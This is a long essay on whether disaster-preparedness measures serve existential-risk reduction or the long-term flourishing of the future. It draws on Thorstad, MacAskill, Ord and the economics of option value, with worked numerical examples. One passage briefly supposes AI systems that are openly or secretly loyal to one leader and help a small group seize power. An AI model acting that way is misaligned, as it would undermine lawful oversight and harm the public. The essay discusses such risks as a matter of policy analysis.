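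In his dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead argued that the general trajectory of our descendants over millions of years and more matters most. That trajectory can improve without any change in the chance of catastrophe. So someone may favour broad efforts because they reduce existential risk, because their ripple effects make society better, or for both reasons, and we can't tell which aim a measure serves from its breadth alone.

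### How long the protection lasts

The value of a reduction in risk depends heavily on how long it lasts. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad works this out from a simple model, which he credits to Ord, where every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the first contributes (1 − r)v, the second (1 − r)²v, and so on, for a total of v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the entire future is worth only 4v.

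Suppose people halve the risk in this century alone. If humanity gets through the century, it gains this century's v and can expect another 4v afterwards, 5v in all. The chance of getting through rises from 0.8 to 0.9, so the expected value of the future rises from 4v to 4.5v, a gain of 0.5v. If people instead halve the risk in every century, r falls to 10 per cent and the future is worth 0.9v divided by 0.1, or 9v. That is a gain of 5v, ten times as much.

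The gain from protecting a single century is the same whatever the starting risk. If r is 2 per cent, survival is worth 50v instead of 5v, but halving the risk adds only one point to the chance of survival instead of ten, and the gain is again 0.5v. The gain from permanent protection does depend on r. Applying the model to periods in between gives these results:

| How long the risk stays halved | Gain if r starts at 20% | Gain if r starts at 2% |
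|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 0.5v | 0.5v |
| 5 centuries | 2.0v | 2.5v |
| 10 centuries | 3.3v | 4.8v |
| 50 centuries | 5.0v | 19.7v |
| Forever | 5.0v | 50v |

In a very dangerous world, protection that lasts ten centuries is worth about two thirds as much as protection that lasts forever, because humanity would probably not survive much longer than that. In a safer world, it is worth less than a tenth as much as permanent protection. Most preparedness measures won't last ten centuries. A grain reserve protects people only while somebody keeps restocking it. Instructions for growing food without sunlight could last much longer, if people keep copies and can still follow them.

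Thorstad grants that institutions for reducing existential risk might last several centuries, but he doubts that they or their successors could still be reducing it millions of years from now. He also shows that even perfect protection for a limited period has limited value, because cutting the risk to zero for N centuries adds N times v, where v is the value of one century.

The case for reducing risk now is somewhat stronger if the future grows more valuable over time. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, removing a tenth of this century's risk gains 0.5v when r is 20 per cent, compared with 0.1v in the simple model. The case is strongest in what Thorstad calls the time of perils, in which risk is high for a few centuries and then drops to a very low level. If risk stays at 20 per cent for two centuries and then falls to 0.1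 per cent, halving this century's risk is worth about 80v, but this falls to about 2v if the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries.

He illustrates the difference with someone who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, the person should spend heavily on staying alive. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to make their remaining time as happy as possible. The case for preparedness as risk reduction therefore seems to depend on later generations becoming safe fairly soon.

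Ord hopes that existential risk will fall as humanity becomes more prudent and patient. Thorstad replies that such virtues could not plausibly reduce risk as much as the argument requires. Unity, for example, might lead a government to care about everyone in the world instead of only its own citizens. Even a country with only 5 per cent of the world's people would then have just 20 times as many people to protect, and India or China would have less than seven times as many. Thorstad gives more credit to an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which richer societies gain less from further consumption, have more to lose, and therefore spend more on safety until risk falls towards zero. But in that model consumption causes the risk, whereas most people who think existential risk is high blame new technology. The result also depends on societies spending close to the ideal amount on safety,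 which they have not done so far.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, gives a reason to favour general measures. He examines Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the value of spending $250 billion to reduce biological risks by 1 per cent. They assumed that humanity would last a million years if no biological catastrophe occurred. When he includes other existential risks, at a total of 20 per cent per century, the cost per year of life saved in one of their models rises from $18–$50 to $7,100–$20,000, because people saved from a pandemic would probably die out for some other reason soon afterwards.

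A targeted measure is therefore worth more once other measures have reduced the rest of the risk. In the simple model, a permanent cut from 20 to 18 per cent gains about 0.6v, while one from 12 to 10 per cent gains about 1.7v. A general measure that lowered every risk a little would make each targeted measure more valuable. But it would have to lower many kinds of risk, and a seed store does nothing about most of the risks that worry Thorstad's opponents, including Ord.

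The simple model can also compare longer survival with better lives. At a risk of 20 per cent per century, making every century 12.5 per cent more valuable adds 0.5v, exactly as much as halving this century's risk. At 2 per cent, the whole future is worth 49v, and an improvement of about 1 per cent is enough to match halving this century's risk. A lasting improvement in society can therefore compete with a temporary reduction in risk, and does so more easily when risk is low. Thorstad's papers don't address whether people can achieve such an improvement, because he treats every existential catastrophe as extinction and measures only the value of survival.

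### Whether futures are all or nothing

All of the long-term value of preparedness would come from reducing existential risk if either of two things were true. The first is that futures divide so sharply into near-worthless and near-best ones that the only possible improvement is avoiding the near-worthless ones. The second is that everything short of existential catastrophe eventually stops mattering.

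The sharp division is Dichotomy, which MacAskill and Assadi reject in their Forethought paper. They define it as the claim that no action can move a future outside the two clusters. If this is true, and differences within each cluster are small, then no action changes K much, and almost all of an action's impact is existential. They consider three defenses of Dichotomy.

According to one defence, any civilisation that is good enough will keep improving until it is close to the best possible. Bostrom suggested something like this, and MacAskill and Assadi compare it to a planet's gravity, which captures objects that come close enough. A civilisation that could achieve 1 per cent of the possible value might then reach 90 per cent. If so, a famine that damaged a country's institutions would either put the good future out of civilisation's reach, which would be an existential catastrophe, or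 do damage from which civilisation would recover.

MacAskill and Assadi reply with the case of an immortal dictator who controls the world. The dictator might find out what is morally best and not care, or avoid finding out for fear of changing their mind. On an economic version of the defence, very rich people eventually run out of useful things to buy for themselves and spend the rest on doing good. But prosperity doesn't guarantee that anyone will aim at the right thing. Some people might want ever more star systems as a collector wants stamps, and others might spend everything on temples to the wrong god.

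The next defence is that value has an upper limit and many futures would come close to it. The common-sense utopia from MacAskill's essays makes this attractive, since few people would give it up for a 99.9 per cent risk of painless extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better. But the limit has to fall within a narrow range, low enough that most surviving civilisations would approach it but high enough that the present world hasn't already.

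A further difficulty is that goodness may have a limit while badness has none. Making a wonderful society ten times larger may not make it nearly ten times better, but a world of torment seems to become about ten times worse when ten times as many people suffer. If so, the worst futures are far worse than the best ones are good. MacAskill and Assadi calculate that, with about 10²² star systems within reach, even a tiny chance of the very worst future could make survival bad in expectation. Preventing extinction would then be a mistake, contrary to Maxipok. A critic could reply that people with access to a painless death would rarely go on living such lives, but this reply fails if their rulers could stop them from dying.

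The remaining defence is that the best use of resources is enormously better than nearly any other, perhaps by a factor of a thousand or more. A civilisation that didn't find and pursue this use would achieve almost nothing by comparison. Evidence from human experience is mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people perceive light, sound and weight on a roughly logarithmic scale, which suggests that the intensity of feelings may not vary that much. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about this defence.

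These defences have different implications for preparedness. If good societies drift towards the best, keeping people alive and reasonably free through a disaster is extremely valuable because it lets that drift continue. If only one rare use of resources matters, most survivors will miss it and end up in the near-worthless cluster. In that case, food reserves prevent many deaths but few existential catastrophes. The case for justifying preparedness by existential risk alone is therefore stronger if the first defence is right.

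MacAskill and Assadi also offer two arguments against Dichotomy in general. The first is that different groups may divide up the future's resources. If one group uses its share in the best way and the others waste theirs, the total value could fall anywhere between nothing and the maximum. A forum commenter replied that if a vast number of groups each took a small share, their differences would average out, and most divided futures would be about equally good. The average would then be hard to influence, and the main task would be to survive until the division. MacAskill and Assadi's argument works better if a few large powers divide the resources, since a change in one of them could shift the total.

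The second argument is that nobody can be confident whether the possibilities are sharply divided or evenly spread, and a mixture of the two is not itself sharply divided. MacAskill and Assadi admit that this is too quick, because Dichotomy might be true mainly in the cases where the most is at stake. The stockpile example shows why that matters. The stockpile raised P from 0.80 to 0.81 and K from 0.10 to 0.102. Suppose those values of K hold only if good societies do not drift towards the best, and there is a one-in-ten chance that they do drift, in which case every surviving civilisation reaches 0.90.

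The expected value of survival is then 0.18, and the stockpile's existential impact rises from 0.001 to 0.0018. Its trajectory impact falls from 0.00162 to about 0.00146, because the improvement makes no difference if every survivor does equally well. Existential impact therefore rises from 38 to 55 per cent of the total. Uncertainty about Dichotomy is enough to show that the stockpile has some trajectory impact, but a small chance that Dichotomy is true can still make averting catastrophe the larger part of its total impact. MacAskill would object that his low estimate of Flourishing already allows for such drift. If so, the chance should not be counted again, and existential impact remains 38 per cent of the total.

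### Whether anything else lasts

Someone who rejects Dichotomy might still think that only catastrophe matters in the long run. The effects of world wars, dictatorships and changes in moral values could fade over thousands of years, whereas extinction is permanent. MacAskill and Assadi call this view persistence scepticism.

MacAskill and Assadi point out that if even worldwide tyrannies eventually fade, the only thing worth preventing is the end of civilisation descended from humans. This would support a rule they call Max-PS, not Maxipok, and the two differ in practice. An AI that killed everyone and built its own civilisation would not count as a failure under Max-PS, so the rule gives no reason to work on making AI share human values. It gives reasons to build shelters and store seed, but not to adopt the clauses and temporary bans that MacAskill and Assadi recommend against lock-in,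 unless these also make extinction less likely.

Persistence scepticism also undermines part of Ord's case. If institutions and values can't have effects that last for thousands of years, then institutions that protect humanity against existential risk can't either. A sceptic can count the 0.5v from halving this century's risk, but not the 5v from halving risk permanently. Lasting security would have to come from something other than today's choices, such as a limit on how many dangerous technologies there are to discover.

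In reply to the sceptics, MacAskill and Assadi describe two ways in which present arrangements might become permanent. Artificial general intelligence could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because digital agents can copy themselves exactly, keep backups in many places and check whether their goals have changed. Settling other star systems could also lock in the distribution of power, if the distances between stars make each system easy to defend. They think lock-in is at least as likely as extinction this century.

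Even a famine whose direct effects were temporary could affect such an outcome. In their example, a dictator holds power for ten years, uses them to secure another 20, and then acquires the technology to stay forever. A preparedness measure that prevented the first ten years would have lasting effects, but only if the technology would otherwise have arrived within those 30 years. Ord argues more generally, without relying on AI, that an early event may determine which of several stable long-term conditions a society ends up in.

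Neither mechanism is certain. One commenter in the forum discussion doubted that even an AI with fixed goals would behave the same way forever, since new evidence could change its concepts and its view of how to achieve those goals. An event could also have permanent effects that nobody can predict. If a drought were as likely to bring down a future tyrant as to create one, a food plan's political effects might last for millions of years and still add nothing to the plan's expected value.

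In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard case for caring about the far future establishes only a minimal view, which doesn't require there to be many ways of improving that future. On an expansive view, there are many, and they determine the value of our options in nearly every choice. Greaves and Tarsney reach no firm conclusion about which view is more plausible. Preparedness can matter on either view, but a claim that it makes surviving futures better requires at least one foreseeable, lasting effect, which the minimal view doesn't guarantee.

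### Whether a lasting dictatorship counts as catastrophe

Another possible defence of a single aim is to count lasting harms, such as a permanent dictatorship, as existential catastrophes. The commenter who would classify most harmful forms of lock-in this way accepts that there are exceptions, such as a universe divided equally between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't. But if exceptions are rare, Maxipok could still be a good guide to most decisions.

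Suppose there are only two possible futures, a lasting dictatorship worth 0.05 and a better future worth 0.40. A preparedness measure cuts the chance of the dictatorship from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, perhaps by preventing a famine that would have brought the dictator to power. This raises expected value by 0.05 × (0.40 − 0.05), or 0.0175.

If only near-zero futures count as existential catastrophes, neither of these does. P is 1 with or without the measure, and K rises from 0.365 to 0.3825. The whole gain of 0.0175 is trajectory impact, so a strict follower of Maxipok has no reason to support the measure.

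Now suppose that any future worth less than 10 per cent of the best feasible one counts as a catastrophe. The dictatorship does, so the measure raises P from 0.90 to 0.95. All the remaining futures are worth 0.40, as they were before, so there is no trajectory impact. The decomposition formula treats catastrophe as zero, so one has to subtract the dictatorship's 0.05 from 0.40 before applying it. This gives an existential impact of 0.05 × 0.35, again 0.0175. (Using 0.40 would give 0.02, which overstates the gain by counting the dictatorship as worthless.)

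The measure does the same good in both calculations. Only the label has changed, and small differences in how existential catastrophe is defined can change it back. *Against Maxipok* describes an existential catastrophe as something that makes the future "roughly as bad as human extinction", which a future worth 0.05 may or may not be. Under the commenter's test, a lock-in is a catastrophe if it leaves the world less than a tenth as good as it would otherwise have been. The dictatorship is worth an eighth of the better future, so it narrowly fails to qualify, although it is worth well below 10 per cent of the best feasible future. Ord's definition includes an "unrecoverable dystopia", which this dictatorship presumably is.

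Even under the wide definition, the claim about indirect risk reduction is false of some possible measures. If the same five points of probability moved from a future worth 0.40 to one worth 0.50, the gain of 0.005 would be trajectory impact even with the line at 10 per cent, though it would be existential impact with the line at 45 per cent. The claim becomes trivial if someone can move the line after seeing the example, because nearly any improvement can then count as averting catastrophe. If the line is fixed beforehand, the claim is about the world and could be false. It implies that nearly all the lasting harms that preparedness prevents are drastic, and that few are the size of the 5 per cent loss in the world government example.

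If MacAskill is right that a surviving civilisation should expect less than a tenth of the value it could have had, then drawing the line for existential catastrophe at 10 per cent of potential value would make many futures in which humanity survives, probably most, existential catastrophes. The risk of catastrophe would be far higher than Ord's one in six, and reducing it would include much of the moral and political work that MacAskill calls Flourishing. Followers of Maxipok could say that preparedness needs only their aim, but that aim would include a large part of Flourishing.

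The narrow definition keeps the two aims distinct and makes the claim easier to test. Under this definition, making extinction slightly less likely is sufficient reason for a seed store, provided the store's cost is low and survival is good on balance. But that reason is no guide to whether the survivors end up under the dictatorship or in the better future, so it gives no basis for choosing between two food plans that save the same number of people and differ only in that respect.

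## Whether keeping options open serves both aims

Someone who can't decide between averting catastrophe and improving the future might leave the decision to later people who will know more. Option-preserving policies allow this by delaying irreversible choices, so they appear to suit a follower of Maxipok and an advocate of Flourishing equally well. Whether they do depends on what later people learn and then choose. Economists worked out the role of learning in the 1970s, in studies of roads and forests.

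### Why waiting can be worth something

*Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) discusses a plan to run a ring road around Paris through public forests. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyses similar choices between preserving land and developing it. Planners who wait a year can still build the road, but once they build it they can't get the old forest back. Nobody yet knows exactly what the forest is worth. If planners simply replace this uncertain value with its average, they will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk, because the average leaves out what they might learn by waiting.

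Economists use "quasi-option value" for the extra value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Fisher (1997) shortens the term to "option value" in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*.

Suppose several countries are considering a treaty that nobody will be able to undo. The treaty is equally likely to be worth 100 or −60, so signing it now is worth 20 on average. If the countries wait ten years, they lose 10 but find out which value is right. They then sign only if the treaty is worth 100, which gives them 100 half the time and nothing otherwise. Waiting is therefore worth 50 − 10, or 40, on average, twice as much as signing now.

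Adapted to the treaty, Fisher's formula for option value is:

E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0)

B is the value of the treaty, zero is the value of not signing, and E is an average over what might happen. The formula takes the average result of choosing after the news arrives and subtracts the best average result of choosing beforehand. Here that is 50 − 20, or 30. Fisher proves that the difference is never negative, but it can be smaller than the loss from waiting. If a ten-year delay would lose more than 30, the countries should sign at once.

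They should also sign at once if they wouldn't learn anything by waiting. After ten years they would face the same odds, and the treaty would be worth 20 minus the 10 they had spent. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that the original result assumes information will arrive whether or not the development goes ahead. That is reasonable for a forest, which botanists can study while it stands. It is less reasonable for a new institution, because people may have to live under it to find out how it works, in which case they would learn more from a trial period than from a delay.

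A permanent ban is also a commitment, though it may look cautious. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives an example in which a forest preserved for good is worth 320 if it turns out to hold valuable genetic information and 60 if it doesn't. If people preserve the forest for now and learn that it doesn't, they can still clear the land, for a total of 140. If the two outcomes are equally likely, preserving the forest forever is worth 190 and waiting is worth 230. By the same reasoning, a permanent ban on settling other star systems would be worse than a temporary one, if later people would lift it only for good reasons.

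Few researchers have estimated option value for real decisions. The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, in which option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. In a survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, by contrast, committing early meant losing the chance to learn more for a year, and the estimated cost of this was more than 75 per cent of what the 158 respondents would pay on average. These results differ too much to indicate how much a delay would be worth in another case.

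### Who makes the later choice

The treaty example gives the later negotiators perfect judgement. Fisher's proof needs this assumption too, since it supposes that whoever chooses later will pick the option with the greatest benefit. Suppose instead that the later negotiators pick the worse option with probability q. If the news is good, their mistake is to turn down a treaty worth 100. If it is bad, their mistake is to sign one worth −60. Waiting is then worth:

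½(1 − q) × 100 − ½q × 60 − 10 = 40 − 80q

At q = 25 per cent this comes to 20, and waiting is no better than signing now. If the later negotiators would be wrong more than 25 per cent of the time, the countries should sign now, even though those negotiators will know exactly what the treaty is worth.

The value of waiting also depends on which mistakes the negotiators make. If they received the information but didn't use it, waiting would be worth 10 if they always signed, perhaps because they stood to profit, and −10 if they never signed.

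Present negotiators can also be wrong. Suppose they believe a good treaty and a bad one are equally likely, but the real chance of a good one is only 30 per cent. Signing now is then worth −12 and waiting is worth 20 − 72q, so waiting is better unless the later negotiators err more than 44 per cent of the time. People who suspect they are overconfident therefore have reason to accept fairly unreliable successors.

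Whether a choice is a mistake depends on its purpose. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets*, a 1992 report, derives an option value from uncertainty about what future people will prefer. If their preferences are the standard, they can go wrong only by failing to get what they want. Philosophers who write about the far future usually use a more demanding standard, by which a civilisation could get exactly what it wants and still be badly mistaken about what is good. By that standard, q could be high even in a well-informed and efficient society.

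### Leaving the question of value open

Bostrom applied the idea of option value to the far future in 2013. He argued that if we are deeply uncertain about our ultimate aims, we should preserve and ideally improve our ability to recognise what is valuable and to steer towards it. This supports averting extinction, which would permanently end that ability. It also supports work on how people will live if they survive, because a population that lost the freedom to think and argue would lose most of that ability too.

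Ord and MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would be safe from calamity and could debate the nature of the good life before settling on a course. MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) treats this as one version of the viatopia he had proposed earlier. Another might be Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which many communities pursue different ideals, people can leave any of them, and none can impose its ideal on the others. MacAskill compares a viatopia to higher ground that lost travellers should head for even if they don't yet know where they want to go.

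He contrasts this approach with designing an ideal society, which has a bad record, and with fixing urgent problems one at a time, which gives little guidance when many large problems arrive together. He looks for things a society would want whatever its goals, as John Rawls did for individuals. His provisional list includes wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and very low levels of catastrophic risk. He adds conditions that help a society choose well, such as keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values, and organising debate so that better arguments win over time.

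In a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill formally defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. On his illustrative figures for survival and Flourishing, the expected value of our own future is 8 per cent of the best, so it would have to rise more than sixfold to qualify. The definition doesn't mention options. A society with every option open but no inclination to use them well would fail to meet it, while one that had already committed itself to a future worth 60 per cent of the best would succeed, unless the word "intermediate" in his informal definition rules it out. Openness is therefore a means to viatopia, and how well it works depends on q.

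One reader of the newsletter thought MacAskill's use of "we" obscured the main problem. Most people can't or won't discuss where society should go, the reader wrote, and even the more enlightened ones agree on hardly anything important. Nozick's scheme partly answers this objection because its communities don't need to share an ideal, though they must still agree not to impose one on each other, and someone has to enforce that agreement.

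Another reader suggested that a society should keep its options open forever and never give a final answer about how to live. In the treaty example, people who always wait lose the 10 and never sign. The suggestion makes more sense as a rule against closing the debate, since a society can act on its best current answer while still arguing about it.

### Whether survivors would use their options well

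The best-known objection to Bostrom's argument concerns the worst futures. Some people aren't sure that humanity's future will be good on balance, because it might contain vast suffering. Defenders of survival reply that people could always decide later to stop, for example by not settling space, whereas extinction is final. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider this a weak argument in their 2018 article, *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* quotes them as saying that most of the expected harm plausibly lies in futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than we could now.

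The forum post adds that a world able to reflect calmly and coordinate on ending itself would be unlikely to have become a dystopia. Mistakes would therefore be most common where they did the most harm. Suppose the future will be worth 100 or −60, with equal chances, and people could painlessly end a bad one. If they were certain to do so, the expected value of survival would be 50, compared with 20 without that option. If they had only a one-in-ten chance of ending it, the expected value would be 23, and nine tenths of the option value would be lost. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, likewise judges the option value of reducing extinction risk to be neither clearly positive nor large.

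Survival is still worth at least 20 in the example, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that reducing extinction risk is good in expectation. They reject only the idea that people can support survival without estimating how good the future will be. If the future's average value were below zero, the option to stop would seldom be enough to justify reducing extinction risk.

The objection is much weaker against the option to improve a mediocre future. A rich, free society might treat digital minds as property, for example, but it could later recognize its mistake, as earlier societies did with slavery. It might fail to, because people who profit from an arrangement tend to defend it, but it would have a far better chance than people living under a malicious ruler. Most of the value of keeping options open therefore probably comes from mediocre futures, where there are mistakes to correct and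 people are free to correct them.

A seed store that keeps people alive preserves the chance to improve things only if the survivors have some freedom to think and some influence over what happens. In a discussion of MacAskill (2025) in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, a commenter argued that promoting Flourishing is more robustly good than promoting survival, since survival might lead to a bad future. MacAskill agreed with the core point but replied that any particular measure to promote Flourishing might not be robust at all. His own proposals for keeping options open illustrate this difficulty.

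### MacAskill's proposals

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), another essay in MacAskill's series, begins its list of possible actions with ways of keeping options open. Most of these ways concern a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. MacAskill expects that many ideas on the full list will turn out to be misguided, or even harmful, on further investigation. He chose them only for their effect on how good the future would be if humanity survives, and warns that some may conflict with reducing existential risk.

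The list starts with preventing autocracy. Advanced AI could help a small group seize power, because the systems might be loyal to one leader, openly or in secret, and a few people might control the most capable ones. MacAskill suggests requiring AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, buying military AI from several suppliers, and having several branches of government oversee it. He also suggests communication tools that are hard to censor, to stop existing autocracies from entrenching themselves. Democracies could stop autocracies from dominating the world by speeding up their own AI development or slowing down that of their rivals. He acknowledges that many of these steps carry risks, such as feeding an international arms race.

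Another proposal is to delay claims on resources in space. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that took a large share of it could turn a brief technological lead into permanent dominance. Nearly all the resources that anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system. Restrictions could range from outright bans to informal norms, and could take effect only when they become relevant, such as when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's. MacAskill thinks that a new treaty could make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, and that few people would object to such a clause now.

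MacAskill also wants major new laws and institutions to expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson took this idea to an extreme in a letter to James Madison, arguing that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, is a more modest example. Its founders began with interim agreements. Negotiations for definitive ones started after five years, and those came into force four years later. According to MacAskill, countries other than the United States joined more readily because the first terms were temporary.

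Intelsat's members ran the network for years under interim terms before fixing its permanent rules, which gave them experience that waiting could not have. The arrangement was also neutral in aim in an ordinary sense, since governments could sign the interim terms without agreeing on the final ones. But much the same governments made both choices, so the example doesn't test what happens when power changes hands in between. A 20-year term could also be far too long during an intelligence explosion. For that case, MacAskill suggests that a law could expire after AI systems have done a certain amount of computing.

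The last of these proposals, slowing the intelligence explosion, would delay many decisions at once. If either the United States or China slowed down alone, the other could overtake it. MacAskill has some hope of cooperation, because leaders have little to gain personally from an economy that doubles every six months, and because each side would probably notice if the other sped up. He also argues that a country is much better off with 80 per cent of an enormous pie than with an 80 per cent chance of the whole pie and otherwise nothing. Countries could limit how many chips or power stations they build each year, which is easier to observe than a change in software.

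### What delay can cost

Keeping one option open often means losing another. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, notes that delaying an action can gradually reduce its benefits or lose the chance to take it. Waiting is better only if people will be better informed later or the action will become more beneficial. The post also treats reversibility as a matter of degree, depending on how far the effects would fade by themselves and how far people could undo them. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. Someone therefore has to judge which losses are lasting and important enough to justify a delay.

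In climate policy, both acting and waiting can cause irreversible losses. A government that waits before cutting emissions avoids spending money it can't recover, but the planet warms in the meantime. Martínez Montero, Brede and colleagues (2023), in *Lost options commitment*, try to count the options that later generations lose. They combined three speeds of cutting emissions, three levels of carbon removal and five ways of using aerosols to reflect sunlight to make 45 long-term plans. They used a simple climate model to see which plans would keep the sea from rising more than three metres in the next 2,000 years. If emissions were very high until 2050, more than half of the plans would fail. If emissions were moderate, most plans would still succeed, but all of those would need carbon removal or long-lasting use of aerosols.

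The moderate path shows why counting options is a poor way to measure their value. Most of the plans survive, but later people can no longer choose to do without two technologies they may dislike. The count also includes duplicates, because plans that differ only in how fast they cut emissions become identical once emissions reach zero. Martínez Montero and colleagues chose the three-metre target themselves, and their method suits people who know what they want to avoid. It is less suited to the long reflection, which is for people who don't yet know what to aim for.

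Governments risk agreeing on a space treaty too early or too late. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critical post, argues that passing one now could be a mistake if superintelligent AI would later help people write a better one. Forethought's essay suggests that only a few years may pass between governments seeing that widespread settlement is coming and the settlement itself. It also considers a successful delay unlikely. By default, whoever grabs the resources first may keep them indefinitely. A treaty with an expiry date would partly address both concerns, because it would be in force when the rush began and could later be replaced by a better one. But when it expired, the strongest power might prefer to have no treaty at all.

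Some commitments are good enough that people should want to make them permanent. Suppose a ban on slavery came up for renewal every 19 years, as Jefferson's rule would require, and each generation had a 95 per cent chance of renewing it. The ban would have only about a 60 per cent chance of lasting through ten renewals. People might restore it after a lapse, but those it had protected would have the least say.

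MacAskill finds temporary commitments most compelling where nobody is yet wise enough to know the right answer, as with the rights of AI systems or the ownership of space. That leaves room for permanent rules on matters where people are already confident. But the two kinds of case are hard to tell apart, since many past societies were confident about arrangements that we now find appalling. A reasonable test is whether a commitment protects people's ability to choose later. Someone who wants to preserve options has to lock in at least the rules that protect those options. A permanent ban on enslaving people or abolishing elections, for example, keeps more choices open than it closes. MacAskill's own list for viatopia includes structures that nobody can easily overturn.

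### Who keeps the options open

Rules of this kind need enforcement. Somebody must be able to stop every country and company that might break a ban on claiming other star systems, or to detect and punish cheating on an agreement to slow AI development. Forethought's essay considers letting one country or one project lead AI development, so that the leader could slow down without being overtaken. MacAskill sees a strong risk that this would produce one extremely powerful entity and make autocracy more likely. He prefers a leading country whose power is spread across several companies, a coalition of democracies that balance one another, or a fully global project.

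An AGI project might become a government even if nobody intended it to. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* takes this possibility seriously and tentatively favours a government-led project over a private one, because company boards are not designed to restrain political power and have never had to. A chief executive who controlled AGI could outwit the board or ignore it. The same problem arises with a body that governments set up to keep the future open, and with emergency powers more generally.

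A ban on space claims could end in a permanent regime that makes the future only half as good, just as an emergency plan can leave lasting powers behind. If the ban would otherwise raise K from 0.10 to 0.11, it is worthwhile as long as the chance of such a regime is below about 18 per cent. If it would otherwise raise K only to 0.102, the limit is about 4 per cent. A modest gain in openness therefore justifies only a weak enforcer, which may be unable to enforce the ban.

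If the value of the future is a product of factors, as in MacAskill's model, this supports an argument for concentrating power. A single good decision-maker might get every factor right, whereas many separate ones would almost certainly get some wrong. Forethought's essay accepts that a single decision-maker could therefore be better in expectation, even if they did somewhat worse on each factor. But it gives several reasons for caution, including that people are bad at judging who is responsible enough to hold such power, especially when judging themselves. MacAskill also thinks that the stakes are highest in worlds where better arguments have a good chance of persuading people, and in those worlds it is more useful to preserve many moral views than to choose one.

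A commenter on a forum summary of the essay *How to make the future better* was more worried about the opposite danger, that in a decentralised and competitive world philosophical progress might go off course more easily and people might lose opportunities far larger than any now foreseen. If that is right, spreading power widely would keep many options open while making it less likely that anyone would recognise the best ones. This disagreement is again about q, because rivals may be too busy competing to think, just as a dictator may be wrong and impossible to correct.

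### Neutral in aim but not in effect

A delay is neutral in aim when its supporters can leave the choice of ultimate goal to later people. Even the temporary ban on space settlement can be neutral in this sense, because a government could support it without relying on MacAskill and Assadi's argument, simply because nobody yet knows who should own the stars. Viatopia is neutral in aim almost by definition, since its conditions include both a very low level of existential risk and the freedom to find a better future.

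The two aims can conflict when waiting is dangerous. Suppose delaying space settlement gives people time to agree on fair rules, which raises K from 0.10 to 0.11, but also keeps everyone on one vulnerable planet for longer, which lowers the probability of survival from 0.80 to 0.79. The delay then has an existential impact of −0.001 and a trajectory impact of 0.0079. An advocate of Flourishing would support it and a strict follower of Maxipok would oppose it, although both might have welcomed keeping options open in principle.

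Some of MacAskill's other proposals could similarly divide the two camps. Speeding up AI development in democracies might prevent a permanent autocracy but leave less time for safety work. He also concludes that concentrating AI development in a single project for safety looks worse once the quality of the future counts. Slowing the intelligence explosion is more likely to be neutral in its effects, because extra time could help people both control AI systems and decide what to do with them. But this depends on everyone slowing down. If only the more careful countries did, the delay could make both survival and a good future less likely.

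The long reflection is the hardest case because it could last so long. If the risk of existential catastrophe stayed at Ord's estimate of one in six per century until people acted on their conclusions, and then ended, a reflection of 1,000 years would have only a 16 per cent chance of being completed. To be worthwhile, it would have to make the future more than six times as good, whereas a ten-year reflection would have to improve it by only about 2 per cent. MacAskill thinks that superintelligent AI could make the reflection fairly short. If it could not be short, humanity would have to become safe before it began, as he and Ord intended. A strict follower of Maxipok could support all the work needed to reach that point. If the reflection then did not affect the risk, all its value would be trajectory impact.

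## Whether people with different values and forecasts can back the same measures

Followers of Maxipok and advocates of Flourishing both assume that humanity's survival is worth having. Other people doubt this, care only about those already alive, or think nobody can tell what a policy will do in a thousand years. If preparedness is neutral in justification, these people should have reasons to back it too.

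### When survival looks like a loss

The stockpile raised the chance of survival, P, from 0.80 to 0.81 and the value of the surviving future, K, by 0.002. Someone who expects the future to be bad on balance might put K at −0.10 instead of 0.10. The decomposition formula still works, but existential impact changes from 0.001 to −0.001 (0.01 × −0.10). Trajectory impact is still 0.00162, because moving from −0.10 to −0.098 is as large an improvement as moving from 0.10 to 0.102. The stockpile is worth 0.00062 to the pessimist and 0.00262 to the optimist. If it raised K by less than about 0.0012, it would do net harm by the pessimist's estimate.

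Disease surveillance, which raised P to 0.815 and left K unchanged, is worth 0.0015 to the optimist and −0.0015 to the pessimist. Faster recovery from a disaster also has positive value to the optimist and negative value to the pessimist, who expects it to bring a terrible final state ten years sooner. A pessimist would support a preparedness measure only if it changed what kind of society survives.

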